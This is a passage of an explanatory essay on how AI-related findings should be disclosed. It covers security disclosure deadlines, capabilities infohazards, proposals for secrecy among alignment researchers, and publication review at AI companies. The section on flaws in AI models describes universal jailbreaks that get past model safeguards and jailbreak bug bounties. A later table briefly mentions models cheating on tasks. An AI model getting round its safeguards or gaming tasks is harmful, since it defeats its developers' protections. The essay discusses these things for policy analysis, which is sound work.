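Project Zero's reason was that attackers can use language models to find flaws faster and to turn a patch into a working attack almost at once, so the extra 30 days of secrecy no longer protected anyone. There were also too many reports to negotiate over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes the team as saying it finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year.

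Anthropic made a similar change within days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that vendors will get 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws found by its Claude models, if Anthropic reports them on or after 1 January 2027. They will get 45 days for other flaws. If a maintainer hasn't answered after 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator.

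There is good evidence that different people now find the same flaws. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand describes reporting a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher had agreed with the makers of several Linux systems to keep a flaw secret for five days, but others had independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports to its reward programme at 15 times the 2023 level. It doesn't give the growth in total reports, so the chance that any one flaw has a second finder may have risen much less.

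In the earlier example, suppose the attackers' monthly chance of finding the flaw rises from 5% to 30%. Their chance of finding it first is then 66% with a three-month wait and 30% with a one-month wait. But the shorter deadline helps only if vendors can meet it. The 2026 list in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that vendors had closed 57 reports by 3 November, only 19 of them within 30 days. Six more were still open past their deadline. Five of those six concerned Google's own Pixel phones or Android, so a vendor can be late even when it belongs to the same company as the finder.

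Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, may find it harder still. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to such projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so the final share should be higher. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to eventually "burn out and give up".

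Security researchers disagree about whether disclosure should have a deadline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended by default, partly because the company expected its models to find more complicated flaws that would take longer to fix. OpenAI kept the right to publish when that was in the public interest.

Some maintainers don't want secrecy either. In *Understandable*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, chris_se (2025) complained that vendors used to ask for secrecy, and now the people who report flaws ask for it. Another commenter mentioned the appeal of a "grand reveal" at a conference. Beren Millidge made a similar complaint about alignment researchers, but a maintainer can at least examine the flaw and refuse to keep it secret.

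### A training speed-up on the same timetable

The independent researcher described earlier found that putting a model's training texts in a certain order saves 20% of the computation. She could treat this as a security flaw and report it to an AI company. The table compares her report with one about a flaw in a phone's image software, under the 90-day deadline and Project Zero's early notice.

| Day | Flaw in a phone's image software | Training method that saves 20% |
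|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finder tells the phone maker, which can repair it | The finder tells an AI company, which can start using it |
| 7 | A notice names the maker and the product, and firms that use the same code prepare for a patch | A notice names the company and the kind of method, and its competitors learn where to look |
| 47 | The maker releases a patch, and people who install it are safe | The company is training its next model with the method |
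| 90 | The finder publishes, and attackers can use the flaw only on phones without the patch | The finder publishes, and every other company can use the method too |

The AI companies most likely to receive a private report about a risky idea are also the most likely to use the idea. A phone maker gains nothing from leaving its phones open to attack, but an AI company gains a lot from more efficient training. If the idea cut the computation needed for the same result by 20%, a company told 90 days before publication could do about 112 days' worth of training in that time, putting it about three weeks ahead of its competitors. After publication, every company would get the same benefit, worth an extra 91 days of training a year.

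She could report to all the large companies at once, so that none got a lead, but then they would all speed up 90 days earlier. She could also approach only a company's safety researchers, if she trusted them to keep the method from their colleagues.

It is also unclear what would count as a fix for a dangerous AI idea. A software patch removes a flaw from every device that installs it, and the published details then help other people write better software. No patch can remove the danger of a cheaper way to train models. That danger would go away if researchers learned to make the resulting systems safe, but they can't promise to do so within a 90-day disclosure deadline or by any other date.

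A partial fix is sometimes possible. Suppose a law applies only to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the new method lets a developer build an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁵, which the law wouldn't cover. A regulator who heard about the method in confidence could lower the limit to cover such models before the method was published. This is the best case for MadHatter's proposal to tell the government first. But lowering the limit would only preserve the law's coverage. It wouldn't stop companies from training stronger models with the computation they save, and it would probably take longer than 90 days.

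A disclosure deadline would make things worse if the report went to an AI company. Project Zero's threat to publish works because a vendor that misses the deadline leaves its customers exposed and has to explain why. An AI company that misses it only loses its head start, so the deadline gives the company a reason to use the method as fast as possible. If the report went to a regulator, the deadline might create some urgency, but only because the finder was threatening the public. Byrnes objects to publishing the virus recipe for the same reason.

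OpenAI's open-ended disclosure timeline would suit a capabilities insight better. A researcher could keep the method private with no publication date but set a day to reconsider. By then, someone else might have published it, it might have proved not to work in larger models, or a regulator might have acted. The review date would stop her from keeping the method secret out of habit, without committing her to publish it while it was still dangerous.

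For AI ideas, even the early notice could reveal too much. Everyone knows that complex software contains flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that Apple has one in its image software. But with a capabilities insight, the general idea is often most of the secret. If a notice said that a respected researcher had found a better way to order training texts, engineers elsewhere could start trying different orders. A vaguer notice would be safer, but it wouldn't help anyone prepare.

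The coordinator's role would also be hard to fill. The coordinator would need to know enough machine learning to judge the report, have no reason to use it, and have influence over the people who could reduce the danger. porby's private research hub needed people with the first two qualities, and no one volunteered. A security coordinator has an easier job, because the vendor is known and everyone agrees on what counts as a fix.

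By default, Project Zero refuses to share unpublished reports with other affected organisations, and it asks vendors not to pass them around unnecessarily. In its experience, sharing under embargo leads to more leaks, slower patches and disagreements about who should be included. This supports Conjecture's rule that only named individuals should know about a secret project, and it is a reason for caution about showing a dangerous idea to a steadily growing group.

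### Checking claims without publishing them

One practice from Anthropic's security work could be useful to people with capabilities insights. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but changing even one letter of the description produces a completely different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can run the formula on it and confirm that the company had written the description by the date it published the hash.

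A researcher could do the same with an idea she is keeping private. She would write a dated description, add a long string of random characters so that nobody could work out the idea by testing guesses, and post only the hash. If someone else later published the idea, she could reveal the full text to show that she had it first. This is better than leaving a sealed description with a colleague, who might leak it.

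It would also give some of the feedback that Millidge found missing, provided that researchers couldn't hide their mistakes. Otherwise, someone could post a hundred hashes and reveal only the one idea that turned out well. When Anthropic withdraws a finding, it keeps the hash and date in its ledger and marks the finding as withdrawn. Researchers who had to account for every hash in the same way would soon have a record of how often their "dangerous" ideas were new or worked. But nobody could force them to reveal the failures, and an idea may still be too dangerous to reveal years later.

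Security researchers also have a better way to test claims. Anthropic pays outside firms to reproduce the flaws its models report, and they confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had reviewed by November, or 94%. That figure includes flaws that had already been reported and ones that maintainers won't fix, so it doesn't show that the flaws matter. Still, nobody has a comparable figure for capabilities insights. A firm can check a software flaw by running the attack on a copy of the program, but checking a training method may mean training a large model.

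### Flaws and dangerous abilities in AI models

The security model works much better for flaws in AI systems that people already use. The most familiar are jailbreaks, which get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The company that runs the model is a real vendor. It can change the model or add a filter, it doesn't profit from the flaw, and a deadline could push it to act. The finder's report describes a weakness in a safeguard and usually doesn't give anyone a better way to train models.

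Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives an address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety problems and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. In *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), the company offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets past the safeguards on many subjects. Invited participants tested a safety system before Anthropic put it into public use, so the company could repair it while nobody depended on it.

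Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader arrangement in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outside researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form, and AI companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against people who look for them in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected. This matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a finder who warns only one company leaves the others exposed when the details come out.

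Longpre's proposal faces a difficulty that is smaller for software, where a vendor can usually fix a coding mistake completely. A company that trains its model to resist one jailbreak may find that a slightly different one still works. Publishing a jailbreak's details after a patch could therefore help attackers more than publishing the details of an ordinary software flaw. Even so, companies can keep reducing the danger from a published jailbreak, whereas no one can do this for a published training method.

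Dangerous abilities that developers discover while testing a model are a harder case. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a plan for handling them in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Developers and others who found evidence of dual-use abilities, which can serve both harmful and legitimate purposes, would send it to a central clearinghouse. Its staff would pass the important reports to the government agencies and companies best able to respond, giving them as much time as possible to prepare.

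Their plan solves the vendor problem by distinguishing the company that built the model from the people who can reduce the harm. If a model can break into hospital computers, its developer can warn the people who protect those computers, who need to know what the model can do but not how the company trained it. The warning therefore doesn't have to reveal any insight into making models more capable.

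Anthropic did something close to this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model to organisations that secure critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. In October Anthropic expanded the programme into three tiers. Members of the most trusted tier, whom Anthropic and the US government vet together, face the fewest restrictions.

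At first the partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. In May Anthropic let them share their findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). The change made sense, because a flaw in shared software affects many organisations that weren't partners, and they can't install a patch until the maintainer learns of the flaw and writes one.

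By late 2026, at least one large AI company, Anthropic, had a reward programme for jailbreaks and a way to give defenders early access to a dangerous model. But Anthropic chose the defenders and set the terms itself, with some help from the government. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a clearinghouse that could compare reports from different developers. Such comparisons would matter if two companies each found a worrying ability that seemed manageable alone, or if a company had a commercial reason to play down what its model could do.

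An early warning helps more when defenders can act on it quickly. With enough staff, they can repair a hospital's software in weeks, but defences against a new biological threat might take years. Only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported are known to have been patched, which suggests that even for software, finding flaws is now much quicker than fixing them.

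## Who decides when researchers disagree about the danger

Someone may share a worrying idea in confidence with a listener who thinks it is harmless. At Conjecture, the infohazard coordinator settled such disagreements. Independent researchers and people at different organisations have no shared coordinator. For them, one LessWrong post proposes leaving the decision to whoever shared the idea, and another proposes publishing almost nothing about AI.

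### Keeping a secret that seems absurd

In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (December 2023), Thane Ruthenis proposed that if an alignment researcher tells someone an idea and thinks it would be dangerous if widely known, the listener shouldn't pass it on, even if the worry seems preposterous. Under this rule, the listener shouldn't even write a post to refute it.

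Alignment researchers have very different theories of how AI could become dangerous, and Ruthenis assumes that one of these theories is roughly right but convinces almost no one beyond its proponents. If people repeat whatever seems harmless to them, they will also repeat the dangerous ideas. The alternative is that researchers confide only in people who already agree with them, which leaves everyone in an echo chamber.

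Suppose a researcher confides an idea that seems dangerous to five colleagues, each of whom has a 60% chance of finding the worry absurd. If everyone who finds it absurd talks freely, the chance that all five keep quiet is 1%. If all five agree to keep quiet whatever they think of the danger, and each has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance is 77%.

One commenter called this a good and fairly standard way to treat any secret. Ruthenis mostly agreed, but thought it was still worth saying. People understand that a personal secret belongs to the person who confides it, but whether an idea is dangerous is a question of fact, so a listener who doesn't think it is dangerous may feel entitled to share it.

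Another commenter wondered whether Bob could stop people from discussing Alice's research just by calling it dangerous. Tamsin Leake said he couldn't, because only the person who told the listener about the research decides whether the listener may discuss it. Ruthenis confirmed this.

Ruthenis saw that an unlimited promise of secrecy would let a stranger on the street stop people from mentioning birds by calling them an exfohazard. He therefore made an exception for listeners who already knew the idea or later discovered it through their own research. With this exception, telling someone a secret doesn't make that person more likely to spread it.

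One reader wanted to make the exception gradual. If he would have discovered an idea himself a week later, he thought the person who told him should be able to keep him quiet only for that week. Ruthenis also restated the rule so that it binds listeners only until they would have learned the idea anyway.

For example, on 1 March 2024 Alice tells Ben that putting training texts in a certain order makes training cheaper, and asks him to keep it quiet. Ben thinks the saving will disappear in large models.

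| What would have happened if Alice had said nothing | When Ben may talk about the idea |
|---|---|
| Ben already had the idea in January | Immediately |
| Ben would have read it in someone else's paper on 20 April | 20 April 2024 |
| Ben's own experiment would have revealed it on 3 June | 3 June 2024 |
| Ben would never have come across it | Never |

Ben can only guess what he would have learned. If he had a 10% chance each month of finding the idea himself, he would probably have found it after seven months, in October 2024, but he couldn't be 90% sure until 22 months had passed, in January 2026. Ruthenis didn't say how sure a listener has to be before talking, and Ben, who thinks the secret is pointless, has a reason to choose the earlier date. The commenter who suggested the one-week limit was also unsure how well such estimates would work in real life.

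Ruthenis acknowledged two other gaps. Alice's remark might steer Ben's research without his noticing, so that he later reaches the same idea and wrongly thinks he is free to share it. Ben might also use the idea to speed up his own AI work without telling anyone. When several people left an AI forecasting and evaluation organisation, a LessWrong commenter made a related complaint that researchers need to be able to talk freely to such organisations without worrying that staff will use what they learn to profit from the AI boom.

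The rule also makes false alarms hard to correct. Ben can tell Alice why he thinks the method won't work, but if she isn't convinced, he can't ask anyone else without breaking his promise. The rule doesn't require Ben's agreement before he hears the secret, so Alice could bind him indefinitely with a trivial idea that happened to be new to him. It would be fairer for them to agree on the terms first, including a date to discuss the matter again.

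### Leake's call to stop publishing

Five months later, Leake proposed a much stricter rule. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argued that nearly all such work should stay in private communication between trusted alignment researchers. LessWrong would concentrate on teaching people to reason better, in the hope that they would see for themselves why they shouldn't build superintelligence yet. Her argument has four main premises:

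1. As in the basic argument for secrecy, alignment is the harder task, and far more people and money go into capabilities.
2. Hardly any research helps only alignment. A design for a safe system is a few changes away from an unsafe one, and methods that make AI more helpful will help whoever uses it.
3. Capabilities researchers gain more from a given idea. If people who focus on alignment tend to be more rational, they are better at working out what they need, so they are more likely to have the idea already.
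4. Alignment has to succeed before capabilities do. An idea that helps capabilities more is therefore harmful, however small its effect.

By the same reasoning, Leake rejected the excuse that an idea is already public. She wrote that if a ship has "85% sailed", people shouldn't bring it up to 87%.

Leake's test is whether a result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. If help is measured by the time a result saves each field at its current pace, this is the same as the ratio rule in Vanessa Kosoy's 2020 thread. For example, a result that saves alignment researchers a month and capabilities researchers a week passes both tests. Leake's disagreement with people who publish is therefore mostly about how much existing research would pass.

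One commenter gave another reason for the second premise. Work that makes AI more useful in the short term also makes it more profitable, which attracts investment in more powerful systems even if capabilities researchers learn nothing new from the work.

The third premise is the weakest. The longest reply argued that alignment researchers probably need outside ideas more, because their work is harder to check. Somebody who wants a better language model can change it and measure whether it predicts text more accurately. No similar test exists for a theory of how a model might deceive its trainers, so the theory's author depends on criticism from other people. Even if alignment researchers are more rational, they may still need colleagues to notice their mistakes.

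The same reply pointed out that most capabilities research consists of experiments, not insights. Another commenter, leogao, wrote that capabilities researchers see too many ideas to take most of them seriously, and don't know which ones are correct. That makes an untested forum post less dangerous than Leake suggests, but it doesn't justify a post that includes convincing results.

The commenter who wrote the longest reply also asked for examples of alignment work that had led to capabilities insights. If Leake thought they were too dangerous to name, a trusted third party could look at them and confirm they existed. That would have let readers check her claim without learning the ideas.

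Another commenter wrote that more than ten times as many people seemed to be working directly on capabilities as on safety. The commenter argued that safety researchers, if about as able as capabilities researchers, could therefore speed up capabilities by less than 10% even if they all switched to capabilities work, while giving up publication might slow safety research by half.

Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away if alignment researchers publish nothing, and that publishing speeds up capabilities by the full 10%. If they publish, the danger arrives after about 9.1 years, and they do 9.1 years' worth of work by then. If secrecy halves their speed, they do only five years' worth in ten years. Secrecy allows more alignment work before the danger arrives only if it slows that work by less than about 9%. The break-even point is probably lower, since published alignment work should help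 capabilities less than full-time capabilities work would.

The calculation assumes that contributions are roughly proportional to the number of people. Someone replied that safety research can help capabilities disproportionately, and that RLHF had turned OpenAI's text predictors into a useful product. The commenter who made the calculation doubted that example. But if a few ideas account for most progress, one result could contribute far more than a proportional share.

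Leake also believed that alignment takes more sequential work, where each step has to wait for the one before. If so, extra years help more and extra collaborators help less, which makes secrecy look better than it does in the calculation. But if a mistake goes unnoticed because nobody outside the group has read the work, every later step may have to be redone.

### Who counts as trusted

Leake didn't say who would choose the trusted researchers. One commenter thought it would be hard to draw that line without being self-serving. The commenter had been studying the basics of deep learning and had written a couple of posts about it, which they thought gave readers a slightly better understanding of the technology. Another participant told them that the posts did more harm than good, and that they should keep working but discuss the work only in private messages. Both took the risks of AI seriously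 but disagreed about whether a beginner's notes were harmful, and Leake's proposal named no one who could settle the disagreement.

Another reader asked how anyone could become an established researcher without publishing. If only established researchers are trusted, the current members of the circle would keep control of it.

Since there was no infrastructure for sharing ideas privately, Leake suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves, and that anyone who found this difficult should stop thinking about AI. She later described a more modest aim, which was to get people to weigh the effects of publishing instead of publishing by default.

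One commenter expected any large private group to attract spies but sketched a system that might contain them. A member in good standing would have to vouch for each new member. Readers would have to declare their intent before opening a restricted post, and the author and other members would see their names. If an account opened too many posts, the system would freeze its access and members would question its owner. Vouching for too many people too quickly would also set off an alert.

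Another commenter noted that a spy could still take screenshots of the posts. The system would mainly limit how many posts one careless or dishonest person could collect. It would also give ordinary members a say in who is trusted, although they would have to question strangers about their reading.

The longest reply recommended a simpler approach, in which researchers form small, lasting groups that trust each other, share work internally and consider its effects before releasing it more widely. Many alignment organisations already worked like this, according to the reply, and Leake ran one herself.

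### What Orthogonal published

Leake founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that works on the mathematical theory of alignment. In its April 2023 announcement, Orthogonal promised "significant caution" about capabilities exfohazards and said it hoped to discuss research with MIRI. It called Conjecture's policy "a sensible precedent" for sharing information internally, and said unlisted posts were a reasonable default for publishing externally. This was the kind of public endorsement Conjecture had failed to get by November 2022, though Orthogonal didn't say it had adopted the rules in full.

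On Orthogonal's donation page, Leake makes the same promise but with "locked posts" as the default. Anyone with the link can read or forward an unlisted post, while presumably only people with permission can read a locked one.

Orthogonal didn't apply either default to its main project, QACI. QACI is an attempt to define a superintelligence's goal mathematically, using what a chosen person would decide if they had as long as they liked to think. Leake and a colleague posted a formal version on LessWrong, where Leake answered detailed questions about it.

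This doesn't necessarily contradict her call to stop publishing. In the comments under that post, Leake said that research on what goal to give an AI tends to be good to publish, unlike research on how to make the AI pursue it. Her examples of the first kind included QACI, decision theory and infra-Bayesianism. But she thought some of this work could backfire, as she believed RLHF had. One commenter replied that studying agency and infra-Bayesianism would also contribute slightly to capabilities.

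Leake may well have been right to make an exception for QACI, which doesn't tell anyone how to train a stronger model. But QACI was her own research, and people who worked on interpretability thought their field deserved an exception too. Outsiders can see what Orthogonal considered safe to publish, but not whether it held anything back.

### Deference in biosecurity

If authors can't be trusted to judge their own work, the obvious alternative is to ask someone senior. Biosecurity researchers in the effective altruism movement have more experience with this, and an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes how it can go wrong. According to the essay, Open Philanthropy, the large funder, in effect controlled all the movement's efforts to bring new people into biosecurity. Its staff were especially cautious about infohazards and had very little time, so newcomers couldn't learn or criticise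 their reasoning in private conversations.

Senior people disagreed about what counted as an infohazard. They also struggled to correct anyone, because explaining why a statement was dangerous might spread the dangerous information further. The essay argues that junior researchers therefore deferred to senior ones without understanding their reasons. A biosecurity researcher who commented on a draft said that newcomers fixated on a "gospel" of approved projects. People had asked this researcher "one too many times" whether they would work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light, which can disinfect air.

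The essay uses protective equipment to show why the reasons matter. Stockpiling powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last only about five years, so the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year before storage. To justify this spending, advocates need to explain which pandemics they fear and why cheaper equipment wouldn't be enough, but they are reluctant to discuss these details. One of the essay author's mentors said that outsiders had become suspicious of advice that came without its full reasoning.

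A grantmaker who led the biosecurity programme at another funder, Effective Giving, replied that infohazards were only one cause of the secrecy. They said their own organisation could share much more if it dealt with ordinary obstacles such as writing time, donor relationships and public relations. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any gatekeeper is withholding information to protect the public or just to save work.

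This testimony comes from one essay, several anonymous contributors and one funder, and it doesn't show that alignment researchers defer in the same way. The essay contrasts biosecurity with the "thriving online discourse" about alignment. Alignment researchers can post on LessWrong without asking a funder, and they can test many ideas on small models, whereas nobody can safely test a pathogen by releasing it. But if most alignment researchers followed Leake's advice, newcomers would struggle, as they do in biosecurity, to learn from gatekeepers who couldn't explain their decisions.

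*Consider keeping your threat models private*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about new ways AI could cause harm, describes a similar drawback. If discussion of these dangers moved to private channels, researchers outside the major organisations would know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously. They would find it harder to do useful work on those risks, or to notice if the leading groups were mistaken.

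### Comparing the gatekeepers

| Who decides | What they know best | What may bias them | Whether anyone can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | The idea and the evidence for it | Wants credit for publishing, or for having found something dangerous | No |
| The person who shared the idea | Why it worried them | Has already decided that it is dangerous | Only by persuading that person |
| A senior reviewer | Earlier research and who might use the idea | Has a favourite theory of AI risk, and may fear blame | The author can ask someone else, who then also knows the idea |
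| A panel | Several areas of research | Members may share the same assumptions | Yes, if the rules allow it |
| An employer | The company's unpublished work and plans | Wants to protect its products and reputation | Usually only inside the company |

Senior reviewers who fear blame mostly have reason to favour secrecy. If they approve a post that helps someone build a stronger model, people may find out who approved it, but hardly anyone will know if they block a harmless post. Beren Millidge argued that status can also push reviewers toward secrecy. Reviewers at companies have commercial reasons both to hide useful methods and to publish impressive ones.

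When several people know an idea, the result also depends on how they combine their judgements. Suppose each of five researchers mistakes a dangerous idea for a harmless one 10% of the time, and a harmless idea for a dangerous one 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the outcomes are very different:

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous idea gets out | Chance that a harmless idea stays secret |
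|---|---|---|
| Anyone who thinks it is safe may publish | 41% | 0.2% |
| One of the five decides for everyone | 10% | 30% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 16% |
| All five must agree to publish | 0.001% | 83% |

If anyone may publish, the person with the laxest standards decides for everybody, as a participant in Kosoy's thread warned. Under Ruthenis's rule, one person decides, whoever shared the idea. In this example, a majority vote makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than one person does. Its advantage shrinks if the five voters are close colleagues who tend to make the same mistakes.

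The alignment field now has a formal panel, but it doesn't decide what to keep secret. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, started with eight senior editors, including Kosoy. The full board hears appeals, and a member of a separate advisory board can serve as an ombudsman for complaints about editors. Authors normally have to post their papers publicly before the journal will consider them. Its founding announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, warns against being too certain about a paper's long-term effects on the world and promises an ethics review only for "demonstrable, immediate harms". Harm from a capabilities insight would rarely be demonstrable or immediate.

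The journal's founders also admit that anonymous reviewers could unfairly get a good paper rejected without being identified. The paper would lose the journal's approval, but everyone could still read the version already posted. If a panel wrongly decided that an idea was too dangerous to publish, no outsider could read it and object.

A panel that judged danger would therefore need an appeals process even more than a journal does, but every appeal would reveal the idea to more people. If a panel of five made the first decision, three new people heard the appeal, and each of the eight had a 95% chance of keeping the idea secret, the chance that nobody leaked it would fall from 77% to 66%.

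## Publication review inside AI companies

An independent researcher who disagrees with a reviewer can publish anyway, but many alignment researchers work at AI companies, where they could lose their jobs for doing that. Like Conjecture's coordinator, these companies have to judge whether a result would help someone build stronger models. They also sell AI models, so they have commercial reasons to keep results from competitors.

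### Anthropic's case-by-case review

In March 2023, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah wrote that the company considers releases case by case and has a "formal infohazard review procedure". He was commenting on the LessWrong announcement of Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*. Someone answering a LessWrong question about public infohazard policies later quoted his words as Anthropic's.

Anthropic divided its research into three kinds. It generally doesn't publish capabilities research, but it does publish alignment science, such as interpretability, and what it calls alignment capabilities, meaning methods like RLHF that make a model better behaved. A reader asked whether this policy was cautious enough. RLHF had also made chatbots more valuable, and the designers of Hyena had just credited interpretability research with inspiring their faster architecture.

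Olah answered that Anthropic doesn't treat any research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and uses the formal procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe.

Outsiders therefore know roughly what Anthropic considers, but not who decides, whether a researcher can appeal or how often the company refuses publication. Anthropic doesn't appear to have described the procedure further since then.

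*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a LessWrong post by a participant in the MATS research programme, reports two conversations with Anthropic staff about how publication works in practice. In late 2023, a prominent member of technical staff told the participant that the company published safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the usefulness of a result against the effort of writing it up. The 2023 conversation gave the participant the impression that Anthropic leaned towards publication but counted commercial harm among the downsides, which Olah hadn't mentioned.

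Some outsiders expected Anthropic to publish more papers. One LessWrong user counted about five in a year from a very large safety team, and suspected that the company was holding back its work on preventing misuse. Another had heard that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and discretion to check work that was "probably fine to publish". He believed this, and gave only a 17% chance that four years later he would think Anthropic had clearly been holding back alignment research to win the race. A third suggested that a demanding review could suppress papers without rejecting any, because busy researchers might not bother to go through it.

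Anthropic has also kept most of its internal policies private. When the same LessWrong user asked for details of its policy on reporting safety violations, an employee replied that checking a document before release takes time, that readers may seize on a misinterpretation, and that publishing a policy doesn't prove anyone follows it. The user largely accepted this and suggested that an outside auditor could read such policies and publish an opinion.

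Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, provides for external review of the company's risk reports, including how to select the reviewers and what access they get. There is no public sign that outsiders also review the company's decisions to withhold research.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Certain "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing.

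Former staff gave mostly commercial reasons. They said DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That could have been ordinary caution if the weaknesses were still unfixed, but publishing an embarrassing result about Gemini isn't dangerous in the same way.

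A fixed embargo suits commercial secrecy better than it suits infohazards. After six months, the company may already be selling a product that uses the idea, so it has less to lose by publishing, but a dangerous idea is probably still dangerous. The delay does have some value for people who want AI progress to slow down, whatever the company's motive, because competitors get the idea later. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, complained that the rules would stifle innovation. People who favour secrecy would count that as a benefit if the innovation is in capabilities.

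This account is based on what scientists told one newspaper, and it isn't specifically about alignment research. DeepMind has continued to publish some alignment work, including a paper of about 100 pages on its approach to AGI safety.

Its research priorities have since moved further towards products. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and, in the past year, had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its protein-structure system (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*). This shift may reduce open publication even if the rules stay the same, because people who work on products usually produce less work that their employer wants to publish.

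### Conflicting accounts from OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparable review policy. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several conflicting accounts from current and former OpenAI staff.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety, mainly on practical dangers such as abuse and biological weapons. He said the company didn't publish most of their work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said it did publish most of its work on existential risk. Both could be right, since they were describing different kinds of safety work. Gao also warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback, and that colleagues who tried to do the same work might feel more pressure.

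Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had faced such pushback on a few projects. A former policy researcher said the approval process had become more burdensome over several years and that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. By contrast, a former employee said the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

The policy researcher's remark is the most worrying because it describes a filter that has little to do with infohazards. A capabilities insight is dangerous when it works, whereas a paper that identifies a problem nobody can solve may be a useful warning. A company that approves papers only on solved problems will publish too few of these warnings.

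Independent groups offer even less to compare. MIRI and Orthogonal had announced defaults. The person who quoted Olah had heard that the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, was once developing a policy. Conjecture had failed to persuade any other organisation to adopt its rules publicly.

### Why companies keep safety research private

*On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that leading AI companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. It calls the practice "safety hoarding" when a company does it for commercial gain, and lists several other possible reasons.

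| Reason | What a company might withhold |
|---|---|
| Advantage | A method that stops models from cheating on tasks, because it also makes them more useful to customers |
| Cost | An effective safeguard that is too expensive to use, because people would ask why the company wasn't using it |
| Reputation | A paper about an unsolved danger, because it would lead to bad publicity |
| Effort | A useful engineering improvement that nobody has time to write up |
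| Danger | A jailbreak that still works, or an interpretability result that shows how to build a better model |

Companies might also save their safety methods for a time of stricter regulation, when being the first to comply would win them customers. Another possible danger is that models learn to misbehave from reading research about misbehaving models. The author thinks innocent reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most of the unpublished work. Outsiders can't check this, because they don't see the research or the discussion about whether to release it.

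If companies hoard safety methods, a competitor might release a model that a hidden method would have made safer, and several companies might pay for the same research. Outside researchers may also neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company is already working on it. The author sees two possible benefits of hoarding. If a model misbehaves in public because its developer lacked a competitor's method, the incident can raise awareness and pressure companies to improve, provided the result isn't catastrophic. Each company also has to build its own safety team, which would then understand its methods better and leave the company less money for capabilities.

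The main evidence that competition can lead to hoarding comes from self-driving car companies. In April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues published an interview study of why these companies are reluctant to share crash data. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as private and as giving their company an edge. One called the data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution could be the first to sell it. Interviewees also worried that the way a company collected and labelled its data could reveal to competitors how it trained its models. Another interviewee described cars from different companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area and collecting the same data again and again.

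Sandhaus and colleagues recommended that policymakers distinguish knowledge essential for safety, which companies should share, from design insights, which they could keep private. They also suggested using universities as intermediaries and helping to pay for data collection.

Interviews can show what people in an industry believe, but not how much companies withhold or how many crashes they could prevent by sharing. The incentive may also be stronger for cars, because a company must demonstrate that its self-driving cars are safe before putting them on the road, while AI companies face no such general requirement. But crash data rarely helps anyone build something dangerous, so caution about infohazards is unlikely to explain the interviewees' secrecy, and the study is fairly good evidence of a commercial motive. The proposed solution is harder to apply to AI, however, because a method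 such as RLHF is both essential for safety and a valuable design insight.

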